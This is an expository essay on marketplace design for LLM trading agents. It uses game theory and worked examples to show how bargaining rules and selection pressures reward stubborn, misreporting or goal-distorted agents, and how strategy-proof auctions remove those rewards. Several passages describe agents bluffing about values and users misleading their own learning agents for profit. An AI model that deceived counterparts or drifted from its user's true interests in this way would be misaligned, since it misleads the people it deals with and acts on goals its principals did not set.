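# Strategy-proof marketplace design and the payoff to stubborn AI agents

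## Stubborn agents, marketplaces and strategy-proof rules

Software agents that run on large language models can now search for goods, bargain over terms and pay on behalf of a person or firm, the agent's *user*. An agent that bluffs about what a deal is worth, or refuses to budge, often gets its user a better price. Behavior that gets better prices tends to spread, because people copy it, buy more of the agents that show it or train new models on its results. This process, called *selection*, can happen without anyone intending it. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how a market's rules affect what participants gain from different behavior, offers a possible solution. Under some rules, called *strategy-proof*, no participant can ever do better than by honestly reporting what a deal is worth to them.

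Suppose one agent bargains for a buyer who values an item at 10, and another for a seller who can supply it at a cost of 0. These are the two sides' *reservation values*, the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off. The *gains from trade*, value minus cost, are 10 at any price. The price only determines how the two users divide them. If the seller's agent refuses to go below 8, the buyer's agent can gain 2 by accepting or nothing by refusing, so it pays 8. If the buyer's agent had also refused to go above 3, there would have been no deal, and the users would have lost the whole 10.

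The seller's agent could have reached 8 in two ways. It could have claimed that the item cost 7.50 to supply, which is a *misreport*, a statement of one's value, cost or priorities that differs from the true one. Or it could have admitted that the cost was 0 and still held out for 8 because its user had set a floor that it could not lower. That is a *commitment*, a binding and visible restriction on one's own later choices. An agent that behaves this way is *stubborn*: it holds to a demand even when conceding would pay it more in the case at hand, and would turn down a final offer of 7 even if that left it with 0. A misreport works only while the buyer's agent has the wrong figure, but a commitment works even when that agent knows all the facts, and works better the more clearly the agent understands it.

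A rule can stop agents from gaining by stubbornness and still reward lying. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each submit a sealed figure to an operator, who carries out the trade if the buyer's figure is higher and sets the price halfway between the two. If the buyer's true value is 10 and the seller's true cost is 0, honest reports give a price of 5. Neither agent can display a demand during the bidding and wait for the other to give in, but the seller's agent can still profit by reporting a cost of 6, which raises the price to 8.

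If the operator instead fixes the price at 5 before seeing any figures, each side can only accept or decline. A false cost no longer moves the price, and a seller's agent that declines loses a sale worth 5. But if the two agents can also trade outside the market, and the seller's agent visibly cannot take less than 8, the buyer's agent gains nothing inside the market and 2 outside, so it will go outside. The fixed price removes the reward for lying, but the commitment still works because it affects the choice of where to trade, which the market's rules do not cover.

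### What a rule can promise

In the haggle, each user's figure is a *private value*, known to neither the other side nor the operator. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns what participants report or do into an allocation (who gets what) and payments. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) applies this textbook definition to AI agents. Each agent sends the mechanism a message, and its payoff is the value of what it receives minus what it pays. In a *direct* mechanism, the message is a report of the agent's own value or cost.

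Write $v_i$ for participant $i$'s true value, $r_i$ for any other report it might make, $r_{-i}$ for everybody else's reports and $u_i$ for its payoff, counted at the true value. The mechanism is strategy-proof if

$$u_i(v_i, r_{-i}) \ge u_i(r_i, r_{-i})$$

for every $v_i$, every $r_i$ and every $r_{-i}$. The last "every" does most of the work, since it covers rivals who lie, rivals who blunder and rivals who cannot change their figure.

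A weaker property, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that truth be best on average, given the probabilities of the others' values and provided that the others are truthful. The halfway rule can have this property. Suppose a buyer's value is 6 three times in four and otherwise 10, a seller's cost is 8 three times in four and otherwise 0, and reports must be one of these figures. A seller with cost 0 who reports honestly sells at 3 or 5 and averages 3.50. Reporting 8 averages only 2.25, because it brings a sale at 9 but only to the one buyer in four who values the item at 10. But a seller's agent that has learned that the buyer's value is 10 will report 8 and collect 9 instead of 5. The weaker guarantee therefore holds only while agents know no more about each other than the designer assumed, which seems a shaky assumption for software that can search a counterpart's past deals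 or coax a limit out of it in conversation. The guarantee also doesn't cover markets where some of the others are untruthful, including any with stubborn agents.

Two further properties concern who bears the cost. *Voluntary participation* means that nobody ends up worse off than by staying out. *Budget balance* means that payments in cover payments out, so the operator needs no subsidy. A simple strategy-proof rule for the haggle fails budget balance. Whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost, the rule charges the buyer the seller's figure and pays the seller the buyer's figure. Neither side's report affects its own price. A lie can only lose a good trade or bring about a bad one, so both sides may as well be honest, and every worthwhile trade happens. But if the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is 10, the buyer pays 0, the seller receives 10, and the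 operator has to supply the 10.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer's value and one seller's cost range continuously over overlapping intervals, no rule can achieve every worthwhile trade, make honesty the best strategy even on average, keep participation voluntary and balance the operator's budget. The halfway rule above achieved all four only because each side had just two possible figures. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) sorts market designs by which of these four properties they give up.

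The *revelation principle* explains why economists spend so much time on honest mechanisms even though real bargaining is full of bluff. Under this principle, a direct mechanism in which participants report truthfully can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. The halfway rule illustrates the proof when value and cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this game in 1983. In its best-known equilibrium, the seller asks 2.50 plus two thirds of its cost, and the buyer bids about 0.83 plus two thirds of its value. An operator could instead collect the true figures and apply these formulas for both sides. Neither agent would then have a reason to misreport, and the trades and prices would be the same as before.

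The honest version of a mechanism also reproduces the original's losses. In that equilibrium a trade goes through only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 2.50, so about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost, whether the traders bluff or the operator bluffs for them. The principle lets a designer who wants to know what is achievable look only at honest mechanisms. Its guarantee of honesty is only as strong as the original equilibrium, so if that equilibrium is Bayesian, telling the truth is best only on average. The principle also covers only what happens inside the mechanism, not commitments an agent made beforehand. Aldridge adds that "truthful" means truthful about whatever the mechanism asks for, and that the honest version need not be simple, fast or even computable.

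### How agents trade at the end of 2026

The standards that agents use to deal with one another specify how messages travel, but not who gets what or at what price. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025, lets one agent discover another, exchange structured messages with it and manage long-running tasks (*Beyond Message Passing*, 2026). *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, and points out that neither protocol guarantees an efficient, voluntary or strategy-proof result. Aldridge, in work on finance, also finds that there are now standards for reaching a resource, paying for it and checking an agent's identity and record, but none for deciding who gets the resource when several agents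 want it.

Shopping protocols involve prices, which the merchant sets. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The August 2026 version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* lists five operations, which create, get, update, complete and cancel a checkout. None of them is a bid or a counter-offer, and the merchant's response fixes the price and the totals. In the UCP specification, "negotiation" means agreeing on software versions and features. A buyer's agent can still influence the price by claiming that its user is, for instance, a student or a loyalty member, which gives it an obvious opportunity to misreport. To prevent this, UCP lets the merchant apply the discount provisionally but forbids completing the sale until the claim is proven or the agent withdraws it. This works for student status, but a merchant can't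 ask for proof of what an item is worth to someone.

The rival Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, also began with checkout, inside ChatGPT. OpenAI narrowed the protocol's use to product discovery in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide *How Does Agentic Commerce Work*. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* reports that US consumers' use of the ChatGPT checkout stayed low from its debut until OpenAI discontinued it. UCP has also had a slow start. PPC Land cites a May 2026 scan of more than 3 million websites that found a detectable UCP file on 26, though merchants who sell through Google's own implementation do not need to host one.

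Retailers, meanwhile, are deciding which agents to let in. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported in October that Amazon blocks outside agents. Later that month, PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) described two policies that are more open. Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and their customer, and is in talks with Meta about how Meta's consumer agent, Muse, should do so. Walmart planned a scheme for November that would let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve each order. Such a cap is a commitment in the sense above, but in a shop with fixed prices it can't secure a lower price and only limits which orders the agent can place.

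Shop prices do not solve the problem of stubbornness. A merchant that charges 8 and refuses to negotiate is doing what the seller's agent did in the haggle, and a buyer who values the item at 10 still pays the 8. The main thing that keeps the merchant from charging 9.90 is competition from other shops. The fixed price of 5 in the earlier example was different because neither trader had chosen it.

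Where agents do bargain, they mostly do it one to one, with no third party overseeing them. Aldridge calls agent markets "bilateral by default", so the 1983 theorem applies to them directly. Some worthwhile deals will fail, and how the gains from the rest are divided depends on bargaining power. The designers of payment standards expect more such bargaining. AP2, a protocol for proving that a user authorised an agent's purchase, includes price negotiation among the tasks that agents will take over. Hood's 2026 draft standard for commerce between agents, *AGTP-Commerce*, specifies a common format for transaction messages, like the one banks use for payments, and again leaves the terms to the parties.

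### Proposals for agent economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to form a vast, unplanned economy of their own, closely connected to the human one. They propose deliberately building parts of it as markets with controlled links to the outside. In their central proposal, which they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents bid it for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The auction succeeds if no user would prefer another's bundle and leftover currency to their own. They also imagine two agents that want the same holiday rental on the same date. One compensates the other in currency for yielding, and the agent that yielded spends it on something its user cares about more.

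Giving agents equal budgets is not enough to make them bid honestly. Tomašev and colleagues want the size of a bid to reflect how much a user wants something, and whether it does depends on who pays what. If winners pay their own bids, every agent has a reason to bid low. The first worry they raise is that more capable agents would bid more skilfully and bring back the inequality that equal budgets were meant to remove. Strategy-proof rules address a similar problem. They make the honest bid always the best one, so strategic skill earns an agent nothing extra, though the agent still has to know what its user wants. In the holiday example, a strategic agent could also feign interest in a rental its user does not want and collect the compensation for giving it up.

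Economists who study AI agents as market participants start with transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents will greatly reduce the costs of learning prices, negotiating, and writing and monitoring contracts. They expect agents to fit into existing workflows at first, then take over routine steps, and eventually lead people to redesign whole processes around what agents can do. Market mechanisms that were attractive only on paper become practical at scale when it is easy to find out what people want, verify their identities and enforce their promises. The paper does not assume that the result will be good. Employers have already been swamped by applications that are easy to submit, and a tool that each person is wise to adopt can leave everyone in a worse equilibrium.

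Technology that makes it easy for two agents to bind themselves to a contract also lets one of them bind itself to a demand and prove that it has. Better elicitation of users' preferences will also help more in some deals than in others. Shahidi and colleagues observe that an agent selling a house needs to know little more than how its user weighs price against speed, whereas an agent buying one has to consider location, commute, schools, layout, age and resale value. The haggle over 10 and 0 is far simpler than either, with one item, one price and two numbers to report, yet even there a strategy-proof rule required giving something up. Which rules prevent an agent from gaining by being stubborn, how many trades do they lose or how much subsidy do they need, and for which kinds of deal can anyone write them?

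## How a market's rules decide which dispositions survive

Selection works on populations, so suppose that many agents meet repeatedly in random pairs to haggle over a surplus of 10, each sometimes buying and sometimes selling. Two flexible agents split the 10 evenly. A stubborn agent insists on keeping 8 in either role, so a flexible counterpart gets 2, and two stubborn agents each get 0.

### Free haggling and a fixed price

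If a share $x$ of the agents is stubborn, a stubborn agent earns $8(1-x)$ on average and a flexible one earns $2x + 5(1-x) = 5-3x$. When 10 per cent of agents are stubborn, they average 7.2, against 4.7 for flexible agents, because they nearly always meet someone who gives in. At 80 per cent, they mostly meet each other and average 1.6, against 2.6 for flexible agents.

The *replicator dynamics*, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory, assume that a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Here that gives

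$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,[8(1-x) - (5-3x)] = x(1-x)(3-5x).$$

The right-hand side is positive when $x$ is below 0.6 and negative when it is above, so any mixed population moves towards 60 per cent stubborn. Both types then average 3.2, so no user gains by switching agents. An entirely flexible population would average 5. The difference comes from the 36 per cent of meetings in which two stubborn agents lose the whole 10.

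Harsher demands waste more of the surplus. If stubborn agents insist on keeping $d$ instead of 8, their share of the population settles at $(d-5)/5$ and the average payoff is $d(10-d)/5$. With a demand of 9, 80 per cent of agents are stubborn and the average payoff is 1.8. As the demand approaches 10, the average approaches zero. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) reached a similar result for a two-stage demand game, in which tough bargaining survives and can waste almost all the surplus.

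The 60 per cent mix also depends on the same agents trading on both sides. If developers breed buying and selling agents separately, the mix is unstable. Once more than 60 per cent of selling agents are stubborn, buying agents do better by being flexible, which raises the payoff to stubborn selling further. Eventually one side is entirely stubborn and the other entirely flexible. No deals fail, but one side's users get 8 from every trade and the other side's get 2.

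Now suppose the market's operator fixes the price at 5 and lets each agent only accept or decline.

| Meeting | Agent's payoff when haggling | Agent's payoff at a fixed price of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible meets flexible | 5 | 5 |
| Flexible meets stubborn | 2 | 0 |
| Stubborn meets flexible | 8 | 0 |
| Stubborn meets stubborn | 0 | 0 |

An agent that insists on keeping 8 must decline every trade, so it always earns 0, while a flexible agent earns $5(1-x)$. The equation becomes $dx/dt = -5x(1-x)^2$, which is negative for every mixed population, so the share of stubborn agents falls toward zero.

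When 60 per cent of agents are stubborn at the start, introducing the fixed price cuts the average payoff from 3.2 to 0.8 on the first day, because only 16 per cent of meetings are between two flexible agents. The average rises to 5 only as stubborn agents disappear, so an operator that judged the fixed price by its early results would probably abandon it.

### Why a distorted agent can earn more

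The haggle is one case of a general pattern. Let $\pi(a,b)$ be what a user earns when its agent takes action $a$ and the counterpart takes action $b$. Let $\theta$ measure the agent's disposition, meaning how far the goal it pursues departs from its user's payoff, with $\theta = 0$ for an agent that simply maximizes that payoff. The agent's action depends on $\theta$, and so does the counterpart's if it can see the disposition and respond. A small change of disposition then alters the user's payoff at the rate

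$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial a}\,a'(0)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial b}\,b'(0)}_{\text{strategic effect}}.$$

The direct effect of a small distortion is zero to first order, because an undistorted agent has already chosen the best $a$, and a small move away from it barely lowers the agent's payoff. The strategic effect is usually not zero, because most counterparts act differently when they face a different kind of opponent.

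Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, turned this observation into a general theorem. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, two sellers each choose how much to supply. Each unit earns a seller 10 minus the seller's own output and half the rival's. Undistorted sellers supply 4 each and earn 16. Now suppose one seller's agent overrates its profit per unit by 0.75, and the rival knows it. The overconfident agent supplies 4.4, the rival cuts back to 3.9, and the overconfident agent's user earns 16.06. If the rival had stayed at 4, that user would have earned only 15.84, so the distortion cost the user 0.16 and the rival's cutback added 0.22.

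If the distortion is a tenth as large, the direct cost falls to a hundredth of its former size, 0.0016, but the strategic gain falls only to about a tenth, 0.02. A small enough distortion is therefore profitable. The rival's user has the same incentive, and selection settles with both agents overrating their profit by about 0.53 per unit. Each user then earns about 15.5, down from 16.

According to the theorem, for almost every combination of payoffs and possible distortions, some degree of distortion raises a player's payoff against an undistorted counterpart. So no process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster will leave a population made up only of payoff maximizers. In some games a little toughness helps and a little softness hurts, while in others the reverse is true. Heifetz and colleagues add that the theorem covers delegation. In almost every strategic interaction, a person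 can gain by sending a delegate whose preferences differ from their own, and an AI agent is a delegate whose preferences a developer can adjust.

The theorem assumes that actions vary continuously, that equilibrium actions are not at the limits of their range, and that counterparts can see each other's dispositions. It does not cover the haggle, which has only two fixed postures, so that case needs the separate calculation above. The visibility assumption matters most. Several earlier papers found that payoff maximization is stable when preferences are completely hidden, though in the two-seller example the distortion survives when the sellers observe each other with some noise. Poulsen's other result also depends on visibility. In the ultimatum game, where one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, selection eliminates toughness in responders unless proposers can directly observe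 the commitment to reject low offers.

Another objection is that these models allow too few kinds of agent. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a 2007 result by Dekel and co-authors that if every possible preference can arise, a wasteful population cannot be stable. In the haggle, agents could invade such a population by holding out for 8 against everyone else but recognizing their own kind and splitting evenly with them. They would earn 3.2 from the existing population and 5 from each other, so they would spread. This works only if the signal they use to recognize each other is hard to fake, since an impostor could give the signal and then demand 8.

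### Toughness under the halfway rule

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, applied the same reasoning to bargainers who can see how tough their opponents are. They found that the population settles at a moderate degree of toughness under an important class of bargaining rules. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, calculated the outcome under the halfway rule for sealed figures, with value and cost again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A tough seller's agent bids as if its cost were higher than it is, and a tough buyer's agent bids as if its value were lower. Each side knows how tough the other is, but not the other's actual value or cost.

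When a seller's agent is known to inflate its cost by 1, buyers' agents respond in equilibrium by raising their bids by 0.25. These higher bids help raise the tough seller's average from 0.70 to 0.74 per meeting. Buyers' agents then gain by becoming tough too, and both sides settle on exaggerating by 1. The share of meetings that end in a trade falls from 28 to 18 per cent, and each side's average falls to 0.54. About 35 per cent of the possible gains are now lost, compared with 16 per cent under the same rule without toughness.

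A well-meant rule change can make toughness more profitable. If dispositions were fixed, the operator could bring about every worthwhile trade by paying each side 1.67 per deal. But a subsidy gives the two sides more to bargain over, so in the model toughness rises to 1.67 and the operator has to pay each side 3.33 to get the same result. Banning all trades in which the value exceeds the cost by less than 5 removes the reward for toughness, but it blocks so many deals that each side averages only 0.42, less than it would earn with toughness and no ban.

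Shared ownership works better, although a merchant and a customer rarely start out as co-owners. If two partners each own half of an item and bid for the whole, an agent that exaggerates the item's value may overpay, and one that understates it may sell for too little. In the model, toughness disappears and the item always goes to the partner who values it more.

### When the counterpart has a dominant strategy

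Every gain from a distorted disposition in these examples came from the counterpart's response. A strategy is *dominant* if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other side does. A strategy-proof rule makes honest reporting dominant. If the counterpart plays its dominant strategy $b^*$, its action does not depend on $\theta$, so $b'(0) = 0$ and the strategic effect vanishes.

This holds for large distortions as well as small ones. With the counterpart's action fixed, the user earns $\pi(a(\theta), b^*)$, and the undistorted agent already picks the $a$ that maximizes this. If the price is fixed at 5 and a seller's agent proves that it will never take less than 8, the buyer's agent still does best by accepting 5, and the only effect is that the seller's agent loses the sale.

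The argument assumes that the counterpart plays its dominant strategy and that the two sides deal only inside the market. Outside the market, for example, an agent can still benefit from a visible commitment that keeps rivals from entering. Honest reporting is also only guaranteed to be at least as good as any other report, so an agent may have no reason to choose it when another report does equally well.

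### Misreports that cost nothing

At a fixed price of 5, an agent that refuses to sell below 4 earns exactly as much as a flexible one. The market eliminates agents that insist on 8, but a floor of 4 never affects a sale at this price. Most strategy-proof rules leave some harmless misreports like this. Game theorists call them *weakly dominated* because honesty never does worse and sometimes does better, though the cases where it does better may not come up. A *strictly dominated* misreport does worse than honesty in every case.

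Chance and new arrivals determine how common the harmless misreports become. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) studies the replicator dynamics with mutation, which in this market would be a steady inflow of new agents that do not copy the successful ones. Suppose such agents replace existing ones at a rate of 0.05, on the scale of the equations above, and half of them insist on 8. The fixed price keeps the share of stubborn agents at about 0.5 per cent. If half of the new agents instead have a floor of 4, the fixed price does not select against them, and their share rises to half. They do no harm until the operator lowers the price to 3, when they refuse to sell.

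Selection can even remove the situations that made honesty worthwhile. *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Cabrales and Ponti, 2000) analyzes a mechanism in which participants report their own preferences and those of two neighbors. A participant's report about itself affects what it gets only if the others' reports contradict each other throughout, and contradictions leave at least some participants with nothing. Participants therefore learn to agree. As contradictions become rare, so does any reward for honesty, and the population can settle on reports that agree but are false. It is certain to converge to the truth if participants respond fully to even the smallest difference in payoff. *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions under which selection does remove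 weakly dominated strategies. One application is first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid.

Truthful bidding survives only if every misreport sometimes lowers the bidder's profit. *The Evolution of Bidding Behavior in Private-Values Auctions and Double Auctions* (Saran and Serrano, 2007) shows this for the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In its model, bidders nearly always repeat their last bid. They occasionally change it, and are more likely to do so the more a different bid would have earned in the last auction. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 6 may lose to another bid of 6 and miss a profit of 4, while a truthful bidder could never have earned more by bidding differently. In the long run, only truthful bids are stable. The result relies on a few obstinate bidders who never change their bids and together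 cover every possible bid, so that every misreport eventually meets a rival bid that makes it less profitable than the truth. Without a dominant strategy, the same process leads to bids of half the item's value in a first-price auction, and to even tougher bids than the usual equilibrium under the halfway rule.

Learning agents can fail to learn truthful bidding when different bids earn them the same amount. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) simulated two agents in a long series of second-price auctions, each using a standard algorithm that shifts towards bids that would have earned more in the past. One user valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. The first user's agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won almost every auction. From then on, the losing agent earned 0 from any bid up to 0.5, so its bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner therefore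 paid about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if the loser had bid truthfully.

Misreporting costs the loser nothing, but it gives other users a reason to lie. A user who values the item at 0.4 and tells its agent so will lose to a rival who values it at 0.5. If the user instead tells the agent its value is 1, the agent will win almost every time at an average price of about 0.27, leaving the user a profit of about 0.13. The auction is strategy-proof for whoever submits the bids, but a user who hands the bidding to a learning agent can profit by misleading that agent. Kolumbus and Nisan found that users have no reason to mislead their own agents in a first-price auction between similar agents, where bidding below one's value is normal.

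The drift depends on the same agent winning every time. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that such learners converge to truthful bids in second-price auctions if users' values are redrawn each round, because an agent that loses one round may win the next. For stable values, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, found that the problem extends to deterministic strategy-proof auctions in general, whenever the winner's agent learns at least as fast as the loser's. They showed that learning agents converge to truthful bids if the auction adds a little randomness, so that lower bidders sometimes win and a truthful bid becomes strictly better than any other.

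A random price has the same effect in the haggle. If the operator draws the price evenly from 0 to 10 before each trade, an agent with a cost of 0 and a false floor of $f$ loses $f^2/20$ per trade on average. With a floor of 4 it loses 0.80, and selection will remove it fairly quickly, but with a floor of 1 it loses only 0.05. The randomness also prevents good trades. A buyer with a value of 6 and a seller with a cost of 4 would trade only when the price falls between 4 and 6, which happens one time in five. Aggarwal and colleagues limit this kind of loss by randomizing only for an initial period and then switching to an ordinary second-price auction. Over $T$ rounds, the revenue lost compared with truthful bidding then grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{3/4}$. For 10,000 rounds, leaving constants aside, the loss is 100 instead of 1,000.

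### What selects among deployed agents

All these results assume that agents become more common the more they earn. Training an agent by reinforcement on its trading profits comes close to that. So does reinvestment, since Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel point out that their equations also describe a market where successful agents take part in a larger share of the trades, as they would if their users reinvested their profits in trading.

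Copying is a less dependable way to eliminate bad strategies. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that strictly dominated strategies can survive if the way people imitate favors rare strategies or common ones, although theorists had generally found that imitation eliminates them. Users who install whichever agent is most popular could therefore keep a bad one in use.

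Customers can switch agents only on the basis of what they notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long classified market in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold for 69 of the company's employees. The stronger models got better prices, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with weaker agents did not realize they were losing out. The experiment compared agents by capability, but stubbornness could be just as hard to judge. In the 60 per cent mix, both types earn an average of 3.2 per meeting, but a user who looks only at completed deals will see the stubborn agent earning 8 every time and the flexible one averaging 3.2. Users may also like a hard bargainer. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people keep shading their bids even when honesty is strictly the best strategy.

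Some buyers of agents care about relative profit, as when a firm ranks negotiating agents by how much more they got than the other side. In the haggle, a stubborn agent then scores 6 against a flexible one and 0 against another stubborn one, while a flexible agent scores 0 against another flexible one and −6 against a stubborn one. A stubborn agent therefore scores 6 more than a flexible one against either type, so stubborn agents take over completely and every user earns nothing. Even the fixed price of 5 no longer removes them, because declining the trade loses both sides the same profit and leaves the score at 0. Relative profit matters less in a large market where agents are compared with the average, since one agent can hardly move that average. In an auction with only a few bidders, an agent ranked against its rivals can gain by bidding just to raise the price that the winner pays.

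## Auctions with one seller and several bidders

When several agents want the same item, their competing bids can set the price, so the seller doesn't have to haggle with any of them. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction, where bids are sealed and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

### Why honesty is the best bid

Suppose an agent's user values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 7. If the agent honestly bids 10, it wins, pays 7 and earns 3. Bidding 8 or 50 would earn the same 3, because the rival's bid sets the price. Bidding 5 would lose the item and earn 0. If the highest rival bid is 12 instead, the agent loses with an honest bid and earns 0. To win, it would have to bid more than 12 and pay 12 for something worth 10, a loss of 2.

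In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest rival bid, so an agent can do no better than to bid the user's true value. Write $v$ for that value and $p$ for the highest rival bid. If $p$ is below $v$, every bid above $p$ earns $v-p$ and every bid below it earns 0, so winning is best, and an honest bid wins. If $p$ is above $v$, winning costs more than the item is worth, and an honest bid loses. If they are equal, the agent earns 0 whether it wins or loses. The agent never needs to know $p$, so it gains nothing by studying its rivals. Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, count this saving among the format's main virtues, since money spent on spying is wasted.

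In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning. If an agent values the item at 10 and its rival bids 7, bidding 10 earns it 0 and bidding 7.01 earns it 2.99. An agent that doesn't know its rival's bid has to guess how far below its value to bid. If there are two bidders and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, both bid half their value in equilibrium. The average price is then 3.33, the same as with honest bids in a second-price auction, so the seller loses no revenue on average by choosing the second-price auction, which is strategy-proof.

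The proof covers only the bidders. A seller can still profit from being stubborn by setting a reserve price, a minimum below which it refuses to sell. In the same example, a seller with a cost of 0 raises its average revenue from 3.33 to 4.17 by setting a reserve of 5. One time in four, both bidders' values are below 5 and the item goes unsold, which wastes an eighth of the possible gains.

### The ascending clock

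A dominant strategy helps only if bidders recognize it. Li (2017) proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, compared with any other strategy, its worst possible outcome from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the other's best.

Sealed bids fail this test. A bidder who values the item at $10 may be tempted to bid $11, because the best outcome of bidding $11 is to win cheaply and the worst outcome of bidding $10 is to lose. To see that overbidding doesn't help, the bidder has to reason case by case and notice that whenever $11 would win cheaply, $10 would too.

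In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit. At $6, a bidder who values the item at $10 earns 0 by quitting and can't earn less than 0 by staying with a plan to quit at $10. At $11, staying can lose money but can't make any. The bidder can therefore decide correctly at each price without predicting what rivals will do.

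Li tested both formats on students in groups of four, bidding for money prizes. In the first five sealed-bid auctions, the price differed from the honest-bidding price by $8.04 on average, and in the next five by $4.99. In the clock auctions, the average errors were $3.19 in the first five and $1.77 in the next five. Clock prices were also 31 percentage points more likely to be within $2 of the honest-bidding price. The errors are large compared with the winner's expected profit, which would be about $4 if everyone bid honestly.

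The theory explains only part of the gap in misreporting. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses an experiment in which bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. The clock didn't change the sealed-bid game, so by Li's standard it shouldn't have helped, yet it removed about half of the gap. Most of the rest came from letting live bidders see their rivals drop out. A marketplace may therefore get much of the benefit from a better display.

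Li also notes that expert strategists in a well-audited auction don't need obvious strategy-proofness, and an agent that can follow the two-case proof above might qualify. Language models as a class don't yet qualify, since *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) finds that auction formats rank in the same order for them as for people, and *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies how simpler interfaces steer them. The clock also doesn't solve the problem for every sale. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) shows that no obviously strategy-proof rule can always find the best allocation of several items, even when each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items in it.

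### Several items at once

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to several items. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss it causes the others. Suppose two agents report these values for a morning and an afternoon slot on a shared machine:

| Agent | Morning | Afternoon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 8 |
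| B | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The best allocation gives A the afternoon and B the morning, for a total value of 9. Without A, B would have had both slots, worth 6, instead of a morning worth 5, so A pays 1 and earns 3. Without B, A would have received a value of 8 instead of 4, so B pays 4 and earns 1.

Suppose A tries to get the morning slot by reporting that it is worth 8. A gets the slot but pays 4, because B is left with an afternoon worth 2 instead of both slots. A's true profit falls from 3 to 2. If A instead stubbornly insists on both slots or nothing, it wins both and pays 6, which also leaves a profit of 2.

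In general, let $\hat v_m(x)$ be the value that participant $m$ reports for allocation $x$, and let $x^*$ be the allocation with the highest reported total. Participant $n$ pays

$$p_n = \max_x \sum_{m \neq n} \hat v_m(x) \;-\; \sum_{m \neq n} \hat v_m(x^*).$$

The first term is the best total the others could have had without $n$, and the second is what they get with $n$ present. If $v_n$ is the participant's true value, its profit is

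$$v_n(x^*) + \sum_{m \neq n} \hat v_m(x^*) \;-\; \max_x \sum_{m \neq n} \hat v_m(x).$$

Participant $n$ can't affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the total value, counting $n$ at its true value and the others at their reported values. The mechanism maximizes this total when $n$ reports honestly. With one item, the formula gives the second-price rule. With one buyer and one seller, it gives the rule that left the operator 10 short in the opening haggle.

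### An agent that always bids 100

Stubbornness in an auction could mean bidding so high that rivals give up. Suppose two agents bid against each other in second-price auctions. In each auction, one user values the item at 10 and the other at 8, and each agent is equally likely to represent either user. A coin toss breaks ties. The table shows the average profit of the agent in each row.

| Agent's bid | Rival bids honestly | Rival always bids 100 | Rival always bids 0 |
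|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Always 100 | 0 | −45.5 | 9 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

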